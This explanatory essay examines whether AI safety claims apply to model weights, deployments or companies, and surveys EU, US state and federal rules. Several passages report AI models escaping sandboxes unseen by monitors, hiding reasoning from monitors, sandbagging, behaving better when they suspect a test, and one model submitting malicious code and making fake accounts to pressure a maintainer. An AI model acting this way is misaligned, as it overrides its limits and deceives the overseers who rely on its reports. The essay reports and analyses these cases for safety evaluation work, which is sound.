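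Downstream engineers also look for common causes of failure, which can defeat several safeguards at once. If the coding agent and its monitor use the same underlying model, both may overlook the same security flaw. If each misses 10% of flaws, 1% would get past both if their errors were independent, but 10% would if they missed the same flaws. Separate tests would give the same scores in either case, so the firm has to test the two together.

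Control evaluations test whether a deployment's safeguards work if the model is uncooperative, so their results apply to that deployment, not to the model.

Deployment Simulation falls between the two approaches. It uses real conversations, as downstream work requires, but it counts faulty replies without measuring their consequences. A false statement about a film and one about a drug dose count equally. A pharmacy that builds an assistant on GPT-5.4 can't tell from the rate of 322 untrue statements per 100,000 replies how many would concern medicines, or how many its pharmacists would catch before a patient took the wrong dose.

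## What can be claimed about the trained model itself

If a developer claims that its weights cannot produce a working cyberattack, the claim covers every deployment that uses them, including future ones.

Let S(m) be the set of systems that someone could build around the weights m, each with its own prompts, tools and scaffold. The model's ability at a task is the best score that any of these systems can reach:

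ability(m) = max score(s), for s in S(m).

A tester scores one system built on the model, so the result is a lower bound on what the weights can do. If the system succeeds at a task, the weights can do it, but the system may fail only because the tester built it poorly.

In Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2 with expert teams, which Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier model Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, so the trial may understate what someone with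 better tools could do with the same weights. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to state what score would have changed it.

### Inability, disposition and resistance to modification

An inability claim is that the model cannot do something harmful. A disposition claim is that the model does not do the harmful thing across some range of requests and settings, even if it could. A claim of resistance to modification is that the inability or disposition survives attempts to change the weights within a stated budget. These attempts usually use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

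| Claim | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot write a working attack on a well-defended server | A scaffold that lets it test and correct its attempts, or fine-tuning that teaches the missing skill |
| Disposition | The model refuses to write such an attack | A scaffold that splits the job into harmless-looking requests, or fine-tuning on examples of compliance |
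| Resistance to modification | A specialist with $10,000 of computing cannot restore the skill or remove the refusals | A larger budget, a cheaper method of fine-tuning, or a scaffold that makes up for the missing skill |

An experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why testers should report inability and disposition separately. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it tried in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45).

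A firm whose users cannot change the weights could start from the 16% figure. Someone who can remove the refusals by fine-tuning should start from the 45% figure, and might exceed that with a scaffold designed for escapes.

The difference matters most for open weights, which anyone can download. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw a faulty model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. A safety claim about open weights must therefore cover every model m′ that someone could make from m within a given budget, and every system that someone could build around m′. It must also hold indefinitely, even as scaffolds improve and fine-tuning gets cheaper.

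Refusals trained into an open-weight model are weak protection against a determined attacker, though they still help with users who never modify the model. An inability is usually harder to undo than a refusal, because teaching a model a new skill takes more data and effort than teaching it to comply. Fine-tuning can also change a disposition by accident. Li and Zhao cite an experiment in which a model began to obey planted instructions after being trained to reject them.

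### The dispute over safety as a model property

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers cannot make weights safe against misuse, because misuse usually depends on information the model does not have. Suppose someone asks a model for an email that tells a colleague to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The email is ordinary office text, and the harm is in the attachment, which the user never shows to the model. Developers could therefore make the model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any email.

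They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary bioengineering, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse the whole subject. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for someone who then adds misleading context. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

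Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They would still have experts attack models before release. Since any model can be misused, the purpose would be to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented.

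The AI governance researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe accepts many of their points but argues that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting. Choosing the best place to intervene takes skill, and a blanket rule against either approach is unhelpful.

The two positions conflict little because they mostly answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge a model safe without knowing its use, and O'Keefe asks whether changing the weights is ever worthwhile. A developer can answer no to the first and yes to the second. Whether a model contains the information needed to make a certain toxin is a fact about its weights, but whether that information endangers anyone depends on who can use the model and what other resources they have.

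Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for agents than for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends both can see the malicious part, unless the attacker divides the work between sessions. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they acknowledge that the argument applies less strongly to other problems. If a model sabotages its own developer's code, for example, the fault is in the model's behaviour, and no hidden fact about the user would make it acceptable.

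### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release.

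Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from general ability in programming and planning, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most of what an attacker needs also has innocent uses.

O'Keefe's position also has some support. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Because the change is in the weights, it applies even on computers where Moonshot has no monitor and cannot suspend an account. Developers of open-weight models have few other protections that stay in place wherever the model runs.

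How much the reduction hinders attackers depends on which tasks the model now fails. If its failures were independent between attempts, an attacker who tried each task twice would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the removal. If the failures are concentrated in tasks that need the missing knowledge, retrying would not help, and the removal would hinder attackers more. An attacker could also find material on cyberattacks elsewhere and fine-tune the model on it. To claim that the reduction lasts, Moonshot would have to let specialists try this and report how much time and computing power they needed.

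Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do. For the published model, the right comparison is with the best tools attackers already had on 4 November, including other companies' open models. Other baselines give conflicting results, since the model is an improvement on an unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro but raises the hacking score from its predecessor's 33% to 81%. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws to be low, but that judgement is too old to settle the question for a model this capable.

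### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

Developers also use inability arguments to address misalignment. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. Showing this is much easier than proving that the model's goals are good.

Let H stand for severe harm through scheming. Let T be stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what the model is and who oversees it. One branch of the argument is that severe harm requires both abilities, and the other is that Gemini lacks at least one of them:

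H ⇒ (T and A)

not T, or not A.

If both statements are true, H cannot happen. The logic is sound, and DeepMind needs to show only one of the two inabilities. It supported the statement about Gemini's abilities with tests on substitute tasks. It based the statement that harm requires stealth on a comparison with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

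Barrett and colleagues, the external reviewers, looked for cases where people caused severe harm without stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, the harm came from access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls.

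The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so the CrowdStrike outage is the better example. DeepMind could reply that the outage was an accident, whereas the safety case is about deliberate harm by a model under observation. But sending out the same file on purpose would have needed little more stealth than sending it by mistake. The objection therefore seems right for any deployment in which one accepted change can reach millions of machines at once.

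Whether harm requires stealth thus depends on the deployment. Gemini may well need great skill to cause a disaster if it only answers researchers' questions in one laboratory, but one unnoticed line might be enough if it can change the code behind Android. The reviewers' complaint in the opening section, that DeepMind had not specified what "internal deployment" covers, therefore matters so much. The unclear meaning of "AI model" affects the other branch, because tests of the weights with a simple scaffold may underestimate the stealth of a system with long-term memory and more tools.

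Barrett and colleagues also found the support for the situational-awareness requirement too weak. The sources DeepMind cites suggest that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but they do not establish that a "basic" level is the minimum needed for severe harm.

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked whether each was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacks top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They gave no numbers, but suppose, hypothetically, that a model without the skill fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time, because the tools are unfamiliar or because it underperforms on purpose. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the model lacks the skill should raise it to only 66% after a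 failure (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50)). More tests would help, but each adds less evidence if they resemble one another, as the reviewers thought the stealth tests did.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a particular problem for inability arguments. The reviewers object that DeepMind provided no proof that it was absent. Hiding an ability takes some stealth, but failing a test on purpose is probably much easier than sabotaging a company under observation. A model without enough stealth for sabotage might therefore still be able to sandbag without getting caught.

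Some harms fall outside the argument because they involve more than one model. In a scenario from the review, a current model weakens the company's monitoring, or staff rely on the model too heavily and let the monitoring decline. A later model then exploits the weakness. The company could therefore be less safe for having used Gemini 2.5 Pro even if every statement about that model were correct.

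Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a common way to counter a developer's bias. Access to unpublished documents might have resolved some of their objections, but probably not their doubt about the evidence. They argue that tests of a black box cannot by themselves justify a deployment that could cause severe harm, and that a developer also needs evidence about its own organisation and working methods.

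### How far a test carries over to use

Once a model passes a test of a dangerous skill, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks that skill. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark. Its training data may have included descriptions of some of them. But an unnamed security firm reported that one in six of Mythos's confirmed finds was a bug that no other frontier model in its tests had caught. For this skill, a safety claim has to rest on the model's disposition or on safeguards such as Fable's.

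A model that succeeds at a task in testing can also do it in any deployment that gives it similar tools, unless something there stops it. If it fails, the result applies only to deployments whose scaffold is no better than the tester's. The firm in the running example should therefore compare its tools with those in the developer's test before relying on the claim that the model cannot attack a well-defended server.

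Dispositions carry over less well. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. AISI's 45% also comes from a sandbox test of Mythos 5.2, but AISI asked the model to escape, left out its refusals and counted only escapes that the monitor missed. Neither figure is a general escape rate for the weights, so which one is relevant depends on the threat. A firm worried about an agent that exceeds its permissions during normal work should look at the 3.1%, while a firm that fears a malicious user with unrestricted access should look at the 45%.

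Some safeguards in a deployment also depend on what the model cannot do. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is more useful if the model cannot carry out its plans without writing them out. AISI tested this dependence by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A firm that replaces GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra but keeps the same monitor may therefore get less protection from that monitor.

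The loss is only partial. In AISI's sandbox experiment, the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, but this remained difficult when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

### When the model suspects a test

Testing a model's disposition relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. Some models show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize or suspect that someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

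A model may consider whether it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or accept it and behave as usual, so the 96% figure does not mean that the good behaviour in those cases was an act. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Evaluation invariance is the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If invariance were perfect, awareness would not weaken the evidence.

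A small experiment suggests that, in at least one setting, Fable 5.2 behaves very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment covers one obvious trap, and telling a model about a test may affect it differently from letting it guess.

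Even so, the experiment helps with estimating how much a low rate could conceal. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀.

As an illustration, we can assume that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios behind Anthropic's 3.1%, although the 96% comes from a different test. If suspicion had no effect, r₀ would also be 3.1%. If it reduced misbehaviour by a factor of about five, as in peralice's experiment, r₀ would be about 13%. If the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, r₀ could be as high as 78%. We can't tell from the measurement alone which of these is correct. Anthropic still rates the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, but acknowledges that the model's more frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real use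 harder to predict.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, as was then its normal practice, and the public model's safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

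Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

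They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that can mistake a real situation for a test may behave the same way in both. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects it is being tested, since the suspicion may be the reason for it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Further behavioural tests may not resolve this if the models recognise those tests too.

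### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from the activity inside its network, so in principle it could reveal a suspicion that the model never writes down. Anthropic used such methods on its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the internal activity connected the model's awareness of being tested with something it chose to do. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

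A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have influenced a concrete choice, so the 43% is more worrying than the same figure would be for passing thoughts. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or only written a more careful explanation. Anthropic could learn more by suppressing the internal signs of awareness, rerunning the same scenarios and comparing the results, although the suppression might also disturb other behaviour.

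On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can pay off within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic is starting to base monitors in its products on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

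The change of focus limits what interpretability can contribute to claims about weights. A full account of the mechanisms might have supported a general statement, such as that nothing in the network could produce a certain plan. A translation of internal activity describes only what the network did with one input. A thousand clean readings, like a thousand clean answers, are evidence about those thousand inputs, and the model may still respond differently to the next one. The readings are useful because they can fail for different reasons from behavioural tests. If a model behaved well while its internal activity indicated a plan to deceive, its developer would have a reason to investigate that was missing from the transcript. But if the translation is sometimes wrong, a clean reading may give false reassurance.

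### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers still make some of their most important decisions about models as a whole. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after safety tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

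The harm from both faults depends partly on the deployment. A model that exceeds its authority can do little damage without tools, and OpenAI could in theory have released GPT-6.1 Astra as a chatbot that had none. But OpenAI cannot inspect every system its customers build, and a tendency to deceive would probably appear in many of them. Withholding the weights from everyone protects all those customers, but it also prevents some harmless uses.

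The same reasoning gives less support to releasing a model. A bad result in one realistic setting may be reason enough to withhold it, but a good result there leaves other settings untested. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but a customer who connects it to a production database still has to find out whether it keeps to its authorised tasks with that customer's tools and instructions.

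## Which units laws and official commitments regulate

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places one set of duties on companies, such as OpenAI, that provide general-purpose models. It places another on companies that provide or use AI systems for certain purposes, which can include customers who build on those models. An AI system here is roughly a deployment. If a developer sells a product built on its own model, both sets of duties apply.

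### European duties for models

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

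Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, but not by citing safeguards. If the weights behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 qualify, Anthropic would have the same duties even if it offered only Fable 5.2.

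The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model for its whole lifecycle, so one model can include several sets of weights. If the coding agent's supplier trains its January weights further and ships the result in February, both versions are legally the same model, although the January tests were run on different weights. The provider has to keep assessing the model throughout its lifecycle, so later versions are not exempt. But anyone who reads a claim about "the model" still has to check which version the provider tested.

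According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals takes far less compute, so a company could remove this important safeguard without taking on any of a provider's duties.

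### What a model report contains

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Developers can sign the Code to help demonstrate compliance, although signing is not conclusive evidence of it. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", but signatories accept that they should consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. If they sell products built on the model, they also have to monitor it inside those products. Supporting a safety claim about the model therefore requires evidence about its likely deployments.

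Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The report describes:

- the model's abilities and tendencies, its intended behaviour and its system prompt
- each version on the market, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- how people use the model, and what the developer assumes about the systems others will build with it
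- the test results, how the developer tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how the risk compares with and without safeguards
- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold

The last item would fill one of the gaps that Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's safety case.

The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Each sample may be a whole trajectory. Five samples without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate is below 45%, so the samples are meant to help the office interpret the test.

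After release, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when they give more users access or let the model use more computing power. They must update the report if something materially undermines its reasoning, for example new tools or a change in how customers integrate the model. For their most capable models, they also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

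The Code leaves the acceptable level of risk largely to the developer. Signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and justify why a model in a given tier is acceptable. They may describe the estimated risk with words such as "moderate", without giving a rate or a level of confidence. The full report goes to the AI Office, not to customers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks. The coding agent's firm may therefore never see most of the evidence about the weights it licenses.

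These duties mostly don't cover ordinary failures. A deleted project folder or a single wrong drug dose from a pharmacy's AI assistant is not a systemic risk.

### European duties for systems, by use

The duties that apply to a system depend on what it is used for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every system in these areas is high-risk. An agent that repairs bugs in ordinary business software is probably not high-risk. If the firm uses the same agent to filter job applications, that use is high-risk even though the weights are the same.

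The firm would itself become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the agent's purpose. It would have to manage the risks, document the system, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that it is accurate and secure enough for this use. Companies that only use a high-risk system have fewer duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

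The firm can't meet all these duties without information about the weights. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, therefore strengthens the duties of suppliers. If someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may put the system to a high-risk use. A company that supplies only the model must agree in writing with the high-risk system's provider on the information and access it will give.

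None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption suits products like lifts, which a manufacturer can keep producing unchanged for years, better than agents, whose owners may replace the weights, prompts or tools every month. Any of these replacements can make an old failure rate invalid, and the Omnibus does not specify which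 of them would count as a significant change of design.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Because safeguards affect whether a system is legal, the same image model could be legal in one product and illegal in another. Safeguards do not, however, affect whether a model has systemic risk.

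The division between model and system also determines who investigates a failure. When one company develops both, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. If the firm builds its recruitment agent on licensed weights, a national authority supervises the agent and the Commission supervises the model. Both regulators would then be concerned with a failure that results partly from the weights and partly from the permissions the firm gave the agent.

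### Frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its requirements depend on both the model and the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", for which the compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

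These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must regularly send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which a law triggered only by public release would not cover.

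The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

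California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. The gap may also widen. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Commission can change its threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An outage as costly as CrowdStrike's would probably not qualify if an agent caused it by accidentally sending out a faulty update.

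Neither state's law places these duties on the coding agent's firm, which only uses a model, or sets a standard for how safe a frontier model must be. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It also argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The objection about existing law fairly describes the two state laws. They help outsiders find out whether a developer follows its safety framework, but a developer with a weak framework can still comply with the law.

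### A single decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a much smaller unit, the individual decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The organisation that controls the personal data must comply, whatever model it uses.

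European data protection authorities consider a decision "solely" automated unless the human involvement is meaningful, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. A recruiter who approved rejections out of habit, as many Claude Code users approved commands, might not meet this standard.

Identifying the decision is also difficult. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A broader Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, would have regulated any choice with a material effect on someone's access to a job or service. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that, under the bill, a small business could have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines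 who sees the advertisement.

Article 22 helps the person a decision affects, but someone has to compare many decisions to detect unequal treatment, such as an agent rejecting older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. In Europe, discrimination law and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are better suited to this problem.

### A continuing session

State laws on companion chatbots regulate what happens during a conversation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. The reminder must tell them to take a break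 and that the chatbot is not human. Both states also require operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

An operator can prove from its logs that the reminders appeared on time, but this is weak evidence that users are safe. A teenager who has four separate 50-minute conversations in a day might never receive the three-hour reminder. The reminders also address only whether users know they are talking to a machine. A user who knows this may still believe a reply that validates a delusion. The suicide protocols do address the replies, but only for one kind of harm.

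Definitions also limit the scope of these laws. California's law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The coding agent would be exempt even if an engineer regularly confided in it.

### Federal practice in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to intervene before and after the release of individual models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's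 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

The government has not published what developers must show under the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still withholding the details in early November. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government tests model weights alone or a product with its safeguards, or what result would delay a release.

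Withdrawing a model affects harmless deployments as well as dangerous ones. If the coding agent had run on one of the two Anthropic models, the firm would have had to stop using the agent for 19 days or switch to weights that the firm had not tested with its own tools.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, applies to companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. Auditors could find that a safety team lacks the authority to delay a release, which no test of a model would reveal. They could also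 approve a company whose next model is unsafe, if its controls exist but rely on poor tests.

The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, according to another Lawfare article. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development. The article argues that the best answer to both concerns is to design the organisation's governance and its relationship with a supervising agency carefully.

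### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the general case for this approach before the Accord. They propose applying a law on frontier risks to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its activities, including how it trains, stores and uses models.

Part of their argument is that training compute is a poor stand-in for danger. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* sets out the case for compute thresholds, which is that compute is fairly easy to measure and correlates strongly with ability within a given type of model, and that a threshold exempts small developers. But in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it could reason for longer before answering. It almost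 certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold then under discussion in California. Hundreds of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model, although none of them would cross the threshold. Caputo (2025) also warns that rules based on the scale of pre-training will become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models.

A regulator that measures compute also has to decide whether to count the compute used to produce artificial training data, or used in a failed run that the developer restarted. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous properties, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties.

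Some risks don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's agents. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a highly capable agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but a weaker model at the same company has it.

Company-based rules also make it less important to define what counts as a new model. A covered company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, and report separately before a major decision. The Commission also makes the definition less important by treating all of a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, but it still needs a rule for cases where another company modifies the weights.

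One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier firms.

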